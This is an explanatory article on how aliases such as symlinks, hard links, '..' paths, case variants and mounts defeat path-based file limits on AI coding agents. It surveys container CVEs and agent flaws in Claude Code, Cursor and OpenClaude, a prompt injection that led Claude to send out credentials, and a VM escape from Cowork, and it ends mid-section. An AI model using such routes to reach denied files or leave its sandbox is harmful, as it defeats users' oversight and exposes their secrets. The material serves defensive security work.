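# Symlinks, aliases and indirection as ways around path-based limits on AI agents

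## How a path leads to a file, and what a path-based limit checks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, run commands and send web requests. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on a developer's own machine, which also holds passwords, private keys and unrelated projects, so both companies let users restrict what the agent can reach. Many of these restrictions specify a path or a web address, such as a file the agent may not read or the only folder it may write in. A path is a name, and one file can have several. Any second name that leads to the same file, program or web resource is an alias. The most familiar kind is the symlink, a small file that holds another path, which the system follows when a program opens the symlink. If a restriction covers one name and the agent uses another, the restriction can fail even when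 the operating system works as designed.

Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code had a flaw of this sort. If a user wrote a rule denying the agent a file by name, the agent could still read that file through any symlink to it that the agent had access to. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, explains that the check on deny rules did not account for symlinks. The severity rating was low, at 2.3 out of 10.

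### What happens to a tool call

The model accesses the disk only through tool calls, which are text requests in a fixed format to read the file at a certain path or run a certain command. The program around the model, known as the harness, carries out each call and returns the result. The model then produces another call or an answer for the user. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core logic of Codex's command-line version.

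Rules apply between the call and its execution. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the harness, not the model, enforces them. Instructions in a prompt change what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. A path-based limit is therefore ordinary code that compares the path in the call with a list of paths, and like other code, it can have bugs.

A deny list names the paths the agent may not touch and leaves the rest open, so an alias gets past it if it isn't listed. An allow list names the only paths the agent may touch, so an alias has to look like one of them, as when a symlink has an approved name but a target elsewhere. A workspace boundary is an allow list with one entry, the agent's project folder, which covers everything beneath it.

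Real harnesses combine these. Claude Code gives the agent access to the folder in which the user started it. It evaluates deny rules first, then rules that prompt the user, then allow rules, and an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. Codex is similar. In an example from OpenAI's *Permissions*, the workspace is writable but a narrower rule denies access to the `.env` file inside it. Projects commonly keep passwords and access keys in a file of that name, so it is the usual file to protect.

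### How the system follows a path

When a program asks for a file, the operating system turns the path into something it can open. The Linux man page *path_resolution(7)* is the reference description of how Linux does this, and macOS works in much the same way.

The system first needs a starting folder. A path that begins with a slash is absolute, and the search starts at the root of the folder tree. Any other path is relative, and the search starts in the current working directory of the program that asked. The same relative path can therefore lead to different files for two programs, or for one program before and after it changes folder. An absolute path can also lead to different files, because a process can have its own root directory or a private view of the folder tree. If the harness runs in one such view and the agent's commands run in another, the same path can lead to different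 files in each.

The system begins at the starting folder and goes through the path one element at a time, looking up each element in the folder it has reached and checking that the process has permission to search there. When an element is a symlink, the system resolves the path stored in the link, starting from the folder that holds the link, and continues from wherever that leads. One symlink can lead to another, but Linux follows at most 40 in a single path. The system looks up the last element in the same way, except that this element need not be a folder and need not exist yet, since the program may be about to create it.

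If the last part of a path is a symlink, opening the path normally follows the link, but renaming or deleting acts on the link itself.

Two dots stand for the parent folder, so `src/../.env` ordinarily means the same as `.env`. But the system applies the dots to the folder it has actually reached. If `src` is a symlink to a folder elsewhere on the disk, `src/..` is the parent of that folder, not the folder that contains the link. A checker that shortens the path as text, removing `src/..` before it looks at the disk, then checks a different file from the one the system will open, without any error message.

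### Inodes, links and mount points

At the end of the walk, the system finds an inode, the record by which a Unix file system identifies a stored file. The Linux man-pages' *INODE(7)* lists the file's type, owner, size, timestamps and permission bits among the record's contents. Names are stored in folders rather than in the inode, as entries that each pair a name with an inode number.

Two entries can carry the same number. Each such entry is a hard link, and neither is the original. According to the Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)*, a symlink points to another name, while a hard link is a reference to the underlying object. A symlink, unlike a hard link, can point to a folder, to a different file system, or to a path where no file exists. If the file's first name is deleted, a symlink to that name leads nowhere, but another hard link still opens the file. The inode keeps a count of its hard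 links, so a program can tell that a file has more than one name, but the count doesn't reveal the other names.

Mount points add another kind of indirection. A mount point is a place in the folder tree where the system has attached another file system or folder, so the path leads to the attached contents instead of what was there before. A bind mount attaches an existing folder at a second place, which gives every file below it two full paths with no symlink in either. Because mounts can put several file systems in one folder tree, and inode numbers are unique only within one file system, a program checking whether two names lead to the same file has to compare both the device number and the inode number.

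The same filename can also be spelled in more than one way. On a case-insensitive volume, as Apple's *FSVolume.CaseFormat* defines it, `FILE.TXT` and `file.TXT` are the same name, and such volumes are the default on macOS. Unicode also allows more than one encoding of the same accented letter. Apple's current file system finds a file under any of these encodings, according to Apple's *Frequently Asked Questions* on that system, so two strings with different bytes can be the same filename.

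Programs that need to know which file a path leads to usually ask for the resolved path, which is the path left after the system has followed all relative parts and symlinks. The standard function for this is `realpath`, and CS50's *realpath* defines its result as an absolute path with no symlinks, `.` or `..`. Deno's *function realpath* notes that a file can still have several resolved paths, because hard links and bind mounts can each supply one.

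Rules for URLs have a similar gap, because several addresses can lead to one resource and a server can redirect a request to an address the rules do not cover. Anthropic warns, for example, that a command rule for GitHub addresses beginning with `http://` will not match the same request made with `https://` or through a shortened link.

### The rule checks a name and the effect falls on an object

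*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), a paper on confining coding agents that an attacker has taken over, traces many of the published exploits to a single cause. A check approves a name, and a later step, often in a different program, maps that name to the object that the agent reads or changes. For files, the name is the string in the tool call and the object is the file that the system opens. The check works only if the name leads to the object that the check assumed it would.

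Commey observes that policies use names because the model emits names and humans can read them. Few people could write a rule about inode 8812450 and remember its purpose a month later. Names also let a rule cover whatever file is at a path, which object identifiers can't do. A user who protects `.env` usually means any file at that path, including one that doesn't exist yet or one that later replaces the current file.

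Unix permission bits are a check on the object itself. They are stored in the file's inode, so they apply under every name the file has. But part of the protection still depends on the path, because Unix also checks search permission on each folder along the way. If a file's own bits are permissive, closing the folder that holds one of its names doesn't protect it from someone who can reach it through a hard link in an open folder.

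The path in a rule can also be an alias. On macOS, `/etc` is a symlink to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a Claude Code deny rule written for `/etc` did not apply to a request that used `/private/etc`, even though nobody had planted a link or tried to hide anything.

### One protected file, five names

In this example, an agent is working in the folder `/work/app` on a case-insensitive disk, and a rule denies reading `/work/app/.env`. The file also has other names, three of which come from Commey's paper: a symlink called `config.txt`, a hard link called `CHANGELOG.txt`, and the spelling `.ENV`.

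A harness could test a request against the rule in several ways. It could compare the requested path with the protected file's path exactly as written. It could resolve both paths and compare the results. Or it could look up the device and inode numbers for both paths and compare those.

| Name in the tool call | Exact text | Resolved path | Device and inode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/app/.env` (plain path) | caught | caught | caught |
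| `src/../.env` (relative path) | missed | caught | caught |
| `config.txt` (symlink) | missed | caught | caught |
| `CHANGELOG.txt` (hard link) | missed | missed | caught |
| `.ENV` (different letter case) | missed | depends on the resolver | caught |

Exact text matching catches only the spelling of the path written in the rule. Resolving the path first works much better, because the resolver follows relative paths and symlinks to the paths they refer to.

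The hard link stores no path for the resolver to follow. `CHANGELOG.txt` is a full entry in its folder, just like `.env`, so the resolver correctly returns `/work/app/CHANGELOG.txt`. The harness finds no rule for that path and allows the read. A more careful resolver would return the same path. To catch the hard link, the harness has to check the inode, if only to see that the link count is above one and stop to ask a person. Commey's prototype does this for direct reads of such files.

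The uncertain cell in the last row comes from a difference between implementations. Commey reports that on macOS, `realpath` returns each existing path element in its stored spelling, so `.ENV` comes back as `.env` and matches the rule. Deno's function of the same name doesn't convert case, so `.ENV` stays `.ENV`. A harness can avoid depending on either behaviour by ignoring letter case when it compares paths. It probably has to do this for files that don't exist yet, because they have no stored spelling to return.

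The inode column is correct for all five names, but the comparison works only if the protected file exists and the harness has its current inode number. Many programs save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old one. This gives the same name a new inode, so a harness that stored the old number would no longer protect the file. All three methods miss a copy of the file's contents, because the copy is a separate object with its own inode. Any method can also fail if a name's target changes between the check and the opening, a flaw known as a check-then-use race.

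Claude Code now tests both the requested path and the path it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both paths match it, while a deny rule applies if either does. A symlink inside the project that points to a private key elsewhere therefore fails the allow rule for the project and triggers any deny rule on the key. This is sensible, since a second name can only make the outcome stricter. However, because the check still compares paths, it can't recognise a hard link.

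Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a system must resolve symlinks before it validates a path. Otherwise, a link inside an authorised folder passes the check even though it leads outside the folder, so a workspace boundary can fail in the same way as a deny rule.

### Failures that are not aliases

An agent can reach a forbidden file in other ways, which are worth treating separately because better path checks don't prevent them.

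An agent gains no new authority by using an alias, whereas a stolen permission gives the agent or an attacker authority it did not have, such as another user's key or an administrator's account. A coding agent typically runs as the user who started it. If that user can read `.env`, the operating system will open the file whichever name the agent uses, so the harness's rule is the only obstacle. An alias also can't give the agent access that the user lacks. Linux ignores the permission bits on an ordinary symlink and checks those of the target, so it refuses to open a link to a file that the user's account can't read.

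A kernel bug is a defect that makes the core of the operating system break its own rules. In the alias cases the kernel follows its rules, so the fix belongs in the harness. Some documented features do resemble bugs, however. For example, the `/proc` folder on Linux contains magic links, which look like symlinks but refer directly to the kernel's own handle on a file. Attackers have used them in exploits because they can bypass restrictions based on mounts.

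In the last case, someone persuades the user. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt gave the credentials file by its usual path, so resolving that path more carefully would not have changed the outcome. The categories overlap when a harness asks a person to approve an action and shows only the name of a link, because the alias then misleads the person.

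## What path traversal and container escape flaws have shown

Path-based limits failed in other software long before anyone applied them to AI agents. Web servers, archive tools and container systems also use names to decide what a request may access, and their maintainers have published flaws in those checks for decades. Most of the flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in the public list of known software vulnerabilities, and an advisory that describes the faulty check and its repair. Several repairs also failed, often for the same reason as the original check.

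### Filtering the text of a path

A web server looks up the path in a visitor's URL under one folder, which holds everything the owner wants to publish. If the path contains enough double dots, it leads out of that folder into the rest of the disk. Security researchers call this path traversal or directory traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list of types of software flaw, covers programs that build a path from outside input, where the path is meant to stay below a certain folder, but fail to neutralise the elements that can lead elsewhere. GCVE's *CWE-22*, a vulnerability database's page on the same weakness, lists 15,947 vulnerabilities.

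A filter that rejects paths containing double dots has to decode the URL exactly as the server will, because a URL can also represent a dot by a percent sign and a code. In 2021 the Apache HTTP Server's developers changed the code that simplifies paths, and version 2.4.49 missed some encoded dots (CVE-2021-41773), so visitors could request files outside the published folders. The first fix didn't cover dots encoded twice, and Apache released a second three days later (CVE-2021-42013). Servers that denied access to the whole disk by default were safer, because Apache applies that rule to the final file path, not the URL.

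Archives have the same problem. A zip or tar file stores a name for each file inside it, and the extracting program creates a file with that name. In 2018 the security company Snyk disclosed a flaw called Zip Slip that it had found in thousands of projects. The projects' code joined the stored name to the destination folder without checking where the resulting path led, so extracting a stranger's archive could write files outside the folder. If one of them overwrote a program or a configuration file, the attacker's code could run later.

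The npm package `tar`, which many JavaScript programs use to extract archives, tried to prevent this by removing the slash at the front of absolute paths to make them relative. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2021-32804* explains that it removed only one slash, so a path that began with several was still absolute.

A related flaw in the same package, CVE-2021-32803, relied on symlinks rather than the spelling of a path. An archive can contain symlinks as well as files, so it can create a symlink to a folder elsewhere and then a file "inside" that symlink. The file's path has no double dots or leading slash, but the file ends up in the other folder. The package was meant to prevent this by checking on the disk that each folder was a real one. To save time, it skipped this check for folders on a list of those it had already created. Vulners' *UB:CVE-2021-32803* describes how an archive could create a folder,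 which put it on the list, and then replace it with a symlink of the same name. The package then skipped the check and wrote later files through the link. NVD's *CVE-2021-32803* (2021), the US government's record of the flaw, lists the fixed versions, which start at 3.2.3 for the oldest supported series. The fix removes a folder from the list when something else takes its place.

The symlink protection soon failed because the directory cache stored names as text. Corgea's *Arbitrary File Creation/Overwrite via insufficient symlink protection due to directory cache poisoning* covers CVE-2021-37712, in which a folder and a symlink had different Unicode spellings that some file systems treat as the same name.

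Checkmarx's *Improper Link Resolution Before File Access ('Link Following')* classifies CVE-2021-32803 as CWE-59 rather than ordinary path traversal (CWE-22). In a typical CWE-22 flaw, the text of the path leads out of the permitted folder, whereas in CWE-59 the text can look harmless while a link on the disk leads out. CWE-61 is a narrower version of CWE-59 for Unix symlinks.

Path traversal flaws are still common. In May 2024, CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed 55 of them in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. After attacks on critical infrastructure, including healthcare, CISA and the FBI issued an alert, *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software*. In it, the agencies complain that the industry has known about the problem, and about effective remedies, for over two decades. Their first recommendation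 is to give each stored file a random identifier and keep the user's name for it in a separate record, so that the user's text never becomes part of a path. This suits a website that accepts uploads but not a coding agent, because the project's own tools expect to find files under their real names.

### Checking and using are separate acts

A program can check that a name leads to the right file and still act on the wrong one, because the disk may change in between. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied flaws in which "the binding of a name to an object changes between repeated references". The binding is which object the name leads to at a given moment. In a check-then-use race, the first reference is the security check and the second is the action.

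The textbook case is a Unix program that runs with administrator rights on behalf of an ordinary user. The user names a file for the program to write to. The program checks that the user is allowed to write to that file, then opens it by name. If the user replaces the file with a symlink to the system's password file between the check and the opening, the program overwrites the password file. Both system calls work correctly, but the name leads to a different file by the time the program opens it.

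This kind of race needs a program that uses a name twice and an attacker who can change what the name refers to between the two uses. The first condition is visible in the source code, but the second may not be, because it depends on who can write to the folders on a particular machine. Bishop and Dilger's method for analysing programs could therefore detect only possible races, though it led them to a real one that nobody had reported.

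The gap between check and use can be only a few milliseconds, but an attacker can usually try again, and one success may be enough. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proposed repeating the check many times, so that an attacker would have to win every round. A year later, Borisov and colleagues defeated the scheme by making path lookups so slow that they could win each round reliably.

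A more reliable fix is to look up the name only once. When a program opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that keeps referring to the same open file even if someone renames the file or puts a symlink in its place. If the program checks the file and then acts on it through the same descriptor, there is no second lookup to interfere with.

A program that checks another program's file access but leaves it to open the file doesn't have that option. In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel described several attempts to build a sandbox, an enforced boundary on what a process can reach. The sandbox intercepted another program's system calls, its requests to the kernel to open a file or start a process, and allowed or refused each one. MIT's *Lecture 7* (2025), which still teaches the paper, uses the example of a web browser that passes a downloaded document to a viewer.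 The document could make the viewer read and write other files and start processes, so the user needed to limit the viewer.

To judge a request to open a file, such a tool has to predict which file the kernel will open. It needs to know the program's current folder, resolve relative parts and symlinks as the kernel would, and keep up with every change. If it gets any of this wrong, it can approve one file while the kernel opens another. Even a correct prediction can go out of date before the kernel acts on it. Another process might swap a symlink or move the current folder, and if two threads share memory, one can change the path after the tool has read it.

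Garfinkel also warned about indirect routes to a resource. For example, one program can pass an open file descriptor to another, which can then use the file without requesting it by path.

A harness that resolves a path, approves it and then passes it as text to a separate program has much the same difficulty. That program will look up the path again later, and the result may differ from the one the harness approved.

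### A helper that uses its own authority for someone else

A symlink gives users no access that they lack, unless a more privileged program follows it for them.

Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an example from the computer-sharing company Tymshare. The company's Fortran compiler wrote statistics about its own use to a file in its home folder. Users weren't allowed to write there, so the administrators gave the compiler special permission to write anywhere in the folder, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file for writing because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

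The compiler had the user's authority, which it needed for the user's files, and its own, which it needed for the statistics. When it opened a file by name, it had no way to specify which authority to use, so the system accepted either. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The failure involved no symlink or race.

The compiler could have checked the user's filename against a deny list, but aliases can get around such a list, and the programmers would have to update it whenever someone put another sensitive file in the folder. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that combine the identity of an object with the right to use it. Under that design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing records has no capability for them to give, so the compiler doesn't need to check for that file.

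An open file descriptor partly does this on Unix, because it both identifies a file and lets its holder use it. This is why so many fixes in container software replace a path with a descriptor.

### How a container gets its own file tree

A container is a group of processes that share the host machine's kernel but have a separate view of the system. Docker and Kubernetes, the best-known programs for managing containers, usually use a smaller program called runc to start them.

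To build the file tree, runc gives the new process a private set of mount points and attaches the folder containing the container's image, a packaged set of programs and files. It then makes this folder the root and detaches the host's tree. Inside the container, `/etc/passwd` now leads to a file from the image, and the host's own `/etc/passwd` has no path. The owner can mount selected host folders, called volumes, at chosen places in the new tree.

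The software that builds and manages this tree often has administrator rights on the host, but whoever made the image or controls a process in the container may control the tree's files and links. So when the software uses a path inside the container, it can become a confused deputy, and a process in the container can change the path while the software is using it.

A flaw in Docker's copy command, `docker cp` (CVE-2018-15664), let a process in a container redirect a copy to files on the host. Docker's background service resolved the requested path within the container's tree, then used the result a moment later on the host's filesystem. In between, the process could replace a folder in the path with a symlink. The service then followed the symlink on the host, where it could read or write any file as administrator. The fix makes the container's folder the root directory for the service's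 helper process before it handles the files, so a swapped-in link leads to a place inside the container.

Entering the container's file tree can create the opposite problem. In another `docker cp` flaw, CVE-2019-14271, a privileged Docker helper changed its root to the container's tree and then loaded a code library by name. The name now led to the container's copy, which an attacker could have replaced, so the helper could run the attacker's code. The fix made the helper load the libraries it needed from the host before changing its root.

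CVE-2021-30465 was a flaw in how runc mounted volumes. Runc checked that the mount destination was inside the container's directory tree, then passed the path to the kernel. Between those two steps, another container with write access to a shared volume could replace a folder on the path with a symlink. Runc would then mount the volume in the wrong place, which could expose the host's file system to the container. An attacker had to be able to start several containers with a particular arrangement of mounts, which limited the risk on an ordinary machine but not on a service that runs customers' containers. Since version 1.0.0-rc95, runc opens the destination, confirms that the opened object is inside the tree, and mounts onto it through its file descriptor.

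### Kubernetes and the return of the name

Kubernetes lets a user mount one subfolder of a volume. In CVE-2017-1002101, which the Kubernetes developers disclosed in March 2018, the host's software accepted the subfolder's path because it began with the volume's path. A container that could write to the volume could put a symlink at that path. When Kubernetes next mounted the subfolder, it mounted the link's target, which could be any file or folder on the host.

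After the repair, Kubernetes resolved the path, checked that it was still within the volume, and opened it one element at a time without following new symlinks. It then used the final file descriptor as the source of the mount, so a later change to the path should have had no effect.

In 2021 the developers had to fix the same feature again, under CVE-2021-25741. Kubernetes ran the standard `mount` command and gave it the descriptor as a special path under `/proc`, the folder through which Linux exposes information about running processes. The command converted this special path back into an ordinary one before using it. This removed the protection, because the ordinary path could have changed since Kubernetes checked it. The developers fixed the flaw by using an option that stops the command from converting the path.

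### Handles that outlast the change of view

A file descriptor that stays open can also be a problem. When runc starts a process in a container, it first works in the host's filesystem, with host files and folders open. If it fails to close one of them, the new process inherits a descriptor for a file or folder that has no path in the container's filesystem.

OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) describes CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc 1.1.11 and earlier. These versions leaked an internal file descriptor, which allowed a new container process to have its working directory in the host's file system. The process could then reach the host's files through relative paths, although no absolute path in the container led there. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and NVD classifies it as an exposed file descriptor.

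Runc had relied on its earlier switch to the container's directory tree to ensure that the working directory was inside the container. Version 1.1.12 checks the working directory's actual location and closes internal file descriptors before the container's program starts. In *runc*, the maintainers' notice to vendors, Sarai (2024) says the patches also harden runc against similar mistakes.

In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three more runc flaws, all involving `/proc`. Some files there control kernel settings, and the container shares its kernel with the host, so a container that can write to those files may be able to take over the machine.

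Runc hides some of these files by mounting `/dev/null`, a device that discards whatever a program writes to it, on top of each one. It used the `/dev/null` in the container's own directory tree without checking that it was the real device. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) explains that an attacker could replace it with a symlink to another file in `/proc` (CVE-2025-31133). The mount could then expose a dangerous file instead of hiding one. The patched version checks that the object is the null device before using it.

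CVE-2025-52565 was a similar error in how runc mounted the container's console that could also make it mount the target of a symlink. According to AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory*, the flaw had existed since version 1.0.0-rc3.

The last of the three, CVE-2025-52881, came from an incomplete fix for CVE-2019-16884. Runc writes security settings for a new process to files in `/proc`. The 2019 fix made runc check that it was writing to a genuine `/proc` file, but not that the file was the intended one. AlmaLinux's *[ALSA-2025:20957] Important* (2025) describes the result as "arbitrary write gadgets and procfs write redirects", meaning an attacker could redirect runc's write to a different kernel file. The new patches use file descriptors and stricter checks to reach the intended file. Linux now has kernel calls that resolve paths under such restrictions.

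By this time runc's developers had been fixing symlink flaws for years and knew the subject as well as anyone. They still missed these cases, which suggests that a newer program, such as an agent's harness, probably has symlink flaws too. Agents also often run in containers, and SandboxEscapeBench tests whether language models can escape them.

### SharedRoot and the disk behind the workspace

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so it usually separates a program from the host more firmly than a container does. Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, because many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic wrote that, in the original design, the VM had access to only the user's selected workspace and `.claude` folder on the host. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic later described it as "mapping in just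 the data you explicitly added to your session", in a post reproduced in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026).

SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) describes an attack on Cowork's local mode on a Mac that researchers at the company Accomplish AI reported in July 2026. Programs in a Cowork session ran under an ordinary account and saw the folders that the user had connected. The VM also contained a writable mount of the host's file system, which only the VM's administrator account could reach. The researchers used a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to become administrator inside the VM. They could then read and change any file available to the logged-in Mac user, including credentials far outside the workspace.

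The two descriptions are compatible if "visible" means visible to an ordinary session, but the difference matters a great deal for security. Anthropic's article separates protections that would survive an attacker becoming administrator in the VM from those that the VM's kernel enforces. By the researchers' account, the rest of the disk was already inside the VM, so the limit to the connected folders was the weaker kind, enforced by the kernel.

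A narrower mount would have limited the damage from the kernel flaw, though better path resolution wouldn't have fixed the flaw itself. If the host had shared only the connected folders, an administrator in the VM could have read little else of the user's data. SOCRadar recommends sharing only those folders, with read-only access where possible.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own Mac, and SOCRadar found no confirmed case of anyone using it against a victim. It's unclear whether the attack works on Windows. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* puts the number of exposed macOS users at roughly 500,000, but that figure comes from Accomplish AI.

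Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and regarded the suggested hardening as an additional layer of defence. It issued no direct fix, according to The Next Web, but the next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoided this route to the user's disk. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, called the issue partially mitigated. People who kept running Cowork locally were still exposed unless they hardened the setup themselves.

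That choice narrowed on 6 October 2026, when Anthropic moved new tasks on its Pro and Max subscriptions to the cloud and removed the local-only option, though users could finish tasks they had started locally (Legouge, 2026, *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*). Rieseberg attributed the redesign to complaints about disk space, battery life and performance, and to work stopping when the user closed the laptop. He didn't mention SharedRoot in the quoted passage, so the move isn't good evidence that Anthropic had changed its assessment of the report.

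In the new design, each session has its own VM on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* tells users to keep the desktop app open and connected if a task needs local files, because the app accesses them for the remote session. An attacker who takes over the VM no longer finds the user's disk mounted there. But the app opens files on the user's computer at the remote session's request, much as Hardy's compiler opened files for its users, so the limit now depends on how the app checks those requests.

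## Aliases that defeated coding agents' file rules

In deciding whether a file tool may open a path, coding agents have repeated many of the mistakes of web servers and container software. But an attacker who wants a developer's files now usually can't log in to the machine or write to its disk, so they rely on prompt injection. They plant text in a web page, a source file or a bug report, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. The agent then requests the file with the user's access to the disk.

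### A survey of eight agents

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for security flaws in eight widely used coding agents. Four were extensions for Microsoft's VS Code editor, and four came with their own editors. The paper calls them A1 to A8 because the researchers were still disclosing the flaws to the vendors.

The researchers placed a proxy between each agent and its model to record the messages, then used prompts that triggered each kind of tool. They also read the published source code of some agents and reverse-engineered others. Parts of A4 and A5 ran on the vendors' servers, so the researchers relied on observed behaviour for those agents.

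Lee and colleagues tested the agents' file tools inside and outside the workspace, using absolute paths, relative paths and symlinks. Three agents read outside files without asking the user, even when given an ordinary path, and one of the three also wrote to them. The paper reports that every agent except A8 mishandled symlinks that led outside the workspace, but A6 had no file tools and used the terminal instead, so the count is six out of seven.

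A1 refused to read or write outside the workspace through ordinary paths, but did not refuse when a link led to the same place. A link adds little for an agent that already reads the whole disk.

These results are from 2025, and it is hard to say which still hold because the agents are anonymous. The paper lists 15 issues with their disclosure status. None mentions symlinks, perhaps because the list leaves out reports that vendors dismissed as intended behaviour. Lee and colleagues attribute most of those dismissals to the vendors' view that the user starts the attack, for example by having the agent fetch a hostile page.

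Public records since then show repeated fixes to Claude Code and the AI code editor Cursor. Other agents may still have such flaws. In *DuneSlide*, Ravia (2026) wrote that his team at Cato AI Labs was disclosing vulnerabilities in "all popular coding agents", though he didn't say how many involved links.

### The rule covered the link but not its target

Claude Code's deny rules did not cover symlinks, a flaw that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.120 and that is listed as CVE-2025-59829. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2025), came out on 3 October 2025 and classifies the flaw under CWE-61, the category for Unix symlinks.

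Another record with nearly the same description followed four months later. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) covers CVE-2026-25724, a flaw that let Claude Code read a file such as `/etc/passwd` through a symbolic link even if the user had denied access to it. According to Terra Security's *The Industry Is Fixated on AI Finding Vulnerabilities*, the company disclosed the flaw on 1 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.7.

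Neither record identifies the faulty code. The first repair may have been incomplete, a later change may have undone it, or the second flaw may have been in a different tool. In the first record, Claude Code "failed to account for symlinks", while in the second it "failed to strictly enforce" the rules through them, which hints that a check existed by then but had a gap.

Whatever the cause, a harness has many places where such a gap can appear. A rule against reading a file has to work wherever the harness can pass the file's contents to the model. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, that includes:

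- the tools that read and search files
- files that the user mentions in a prompt
- images whose path the user pastes
- files that Claude Code rereads after they change
- text that a connected editor shares.

Read rules began blocking the tool that writes whole files in version 2.1.228, and began covering pasted image paths in version 2.1.290. Anthropic says it makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply read rules across its tools. The rules don't cover subprocesses such as a script that opens files itself.

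A third Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-39861, allowed writes outside the workspace. Claude Code could run commands in a sandbox that blocked such writes, but a sandboxed command could still create a symlink in the workspace that pointed outside it. The command couldn't write through the link. However, Claude Code's own process ran outside the sandbox, and when it later wrote to a path that went through the link, it changed the outside location without asking the user.

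According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-39861*, neither the sandboxed command nor the unsandboxed application could write outside the workspace on its own. The application was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its wider access on a path that a more restricted program had prepared. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) lists it under path traversal and symlink following.

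Claude Code's edit and write tools now refuse a path that is itself a symlink and direct the model to the link's target. The model must then request the real file, and the rules apply to that path. A write can still pass through a symlinked folder. If it would end up outside the workspace, the mode that otherwise accepts edits no longer approves it automatically. Claude Code's automatic mode asks the user unless a rule allows the write, and the prompt shows the resolved path. In a related group of flaws known as GhostApproval, users saw only the link's name and approved a write to a different file.

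### The check failed and the write went ahead

Cursor's write tool resolved symlinks before writing to a file and confirmed that the resulting path was inside the workspace. But if it couldn't resolve the path, it checked the original path instead. A symlink in the workspace has a path in the workspace, so the check passed and the write followed the link to its target.

MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) covers this flaw, CVE-2026-50549. Path resolution could fail if the target didn't exist or the path lacked read permission. An agent acting on malicious instructions could create either condition and so choose when the real check would fail.

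Cursor's fallback was probably meant to let agents create new files. A standard resolver returns an error for a file that doesn't exist yet, so a harness that refused every unresolvable path couldn't create any. Cursor's mistake was to treat every resolution failure as harmless. A harness can instead resolve the parent folder, which should already exist, and then check whether the last element of the path is a link.

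According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools block an operation if they can't determine where the path leads, for example because its symlinks form a loop. When a tool opens an approved file, it also confirms that the path still resolves to the approved location. This makes it harder for an attacker to exploit a check-then-use race by replacing the link after approval.

The consequences in Cursor were serious because the agent's write tool could reach the helper program that sandboxed its terminal commands. Cursor ran those commands in the sandbox by default, without asking the user about each one. If the agent overwrote the helper, later commands ran with the user's full access.

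Ravia reported the flaw on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the report four days later, saying its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Cursor's security team reopened the case after Ravia's team escalated it, and version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed the flaw. The flaw's public record appeared on 25 June.

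Ravia's team found a second flaw that involved no link. Cursor let a sandboxed command write to its working folder, which the agent could set in the tool call. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that a malicious agent could choose a sensitive folder and so make it writable inside the sandbox. Better path resolution would not have helped, because the agent could set the sandbox's boundary itself. Version 3.0 fixed this flaw too.

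### The check never ran

OpenClaude, a coding agent that Gitlawb publishes on GitHub, used a function to decide whether a shell command needed permission. One of the agent's settings allowed sandboxed commands to run without a prompt. If that setting was on and the user had written no explicit deny rule, the function returned "allow" before reaching the code that compared the command's paths with the permitted folders.

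A path with enough double dots could lead out of the permitted folder, as in the web server flaws of decades earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2026-35570* (2026) covers the error, which version 0.5.1 fixed. Tests of the path comparison alone would not have found it, because the comparison could be correct and the fault was in how the program decided when to call it.

A sandbox and a path rule can enforce different limits. If a sandbox restricts writing but leaves most of the disk readable, for example, the path rule is the only protection for private files. The developers may nonetheless have considered the path check redundant for sandboxed commands. The npm package `tar` had a similar problem when it skipped its symlink check for folders it had already created. Both programs skipped a check because of an assumption about safety that an attacker could make false or that was never quite true.

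Lee and colleagues found another way a check could be skipped. In its default setting, A3 asked the user about a terminal command only if the model marked the command as needing approval, and planted text could cause the model to mark it as safe. The approval prompt worked properly, but whether it appeared depended on the model it was supposed to restrain.

### The comparison was too loose or too literal

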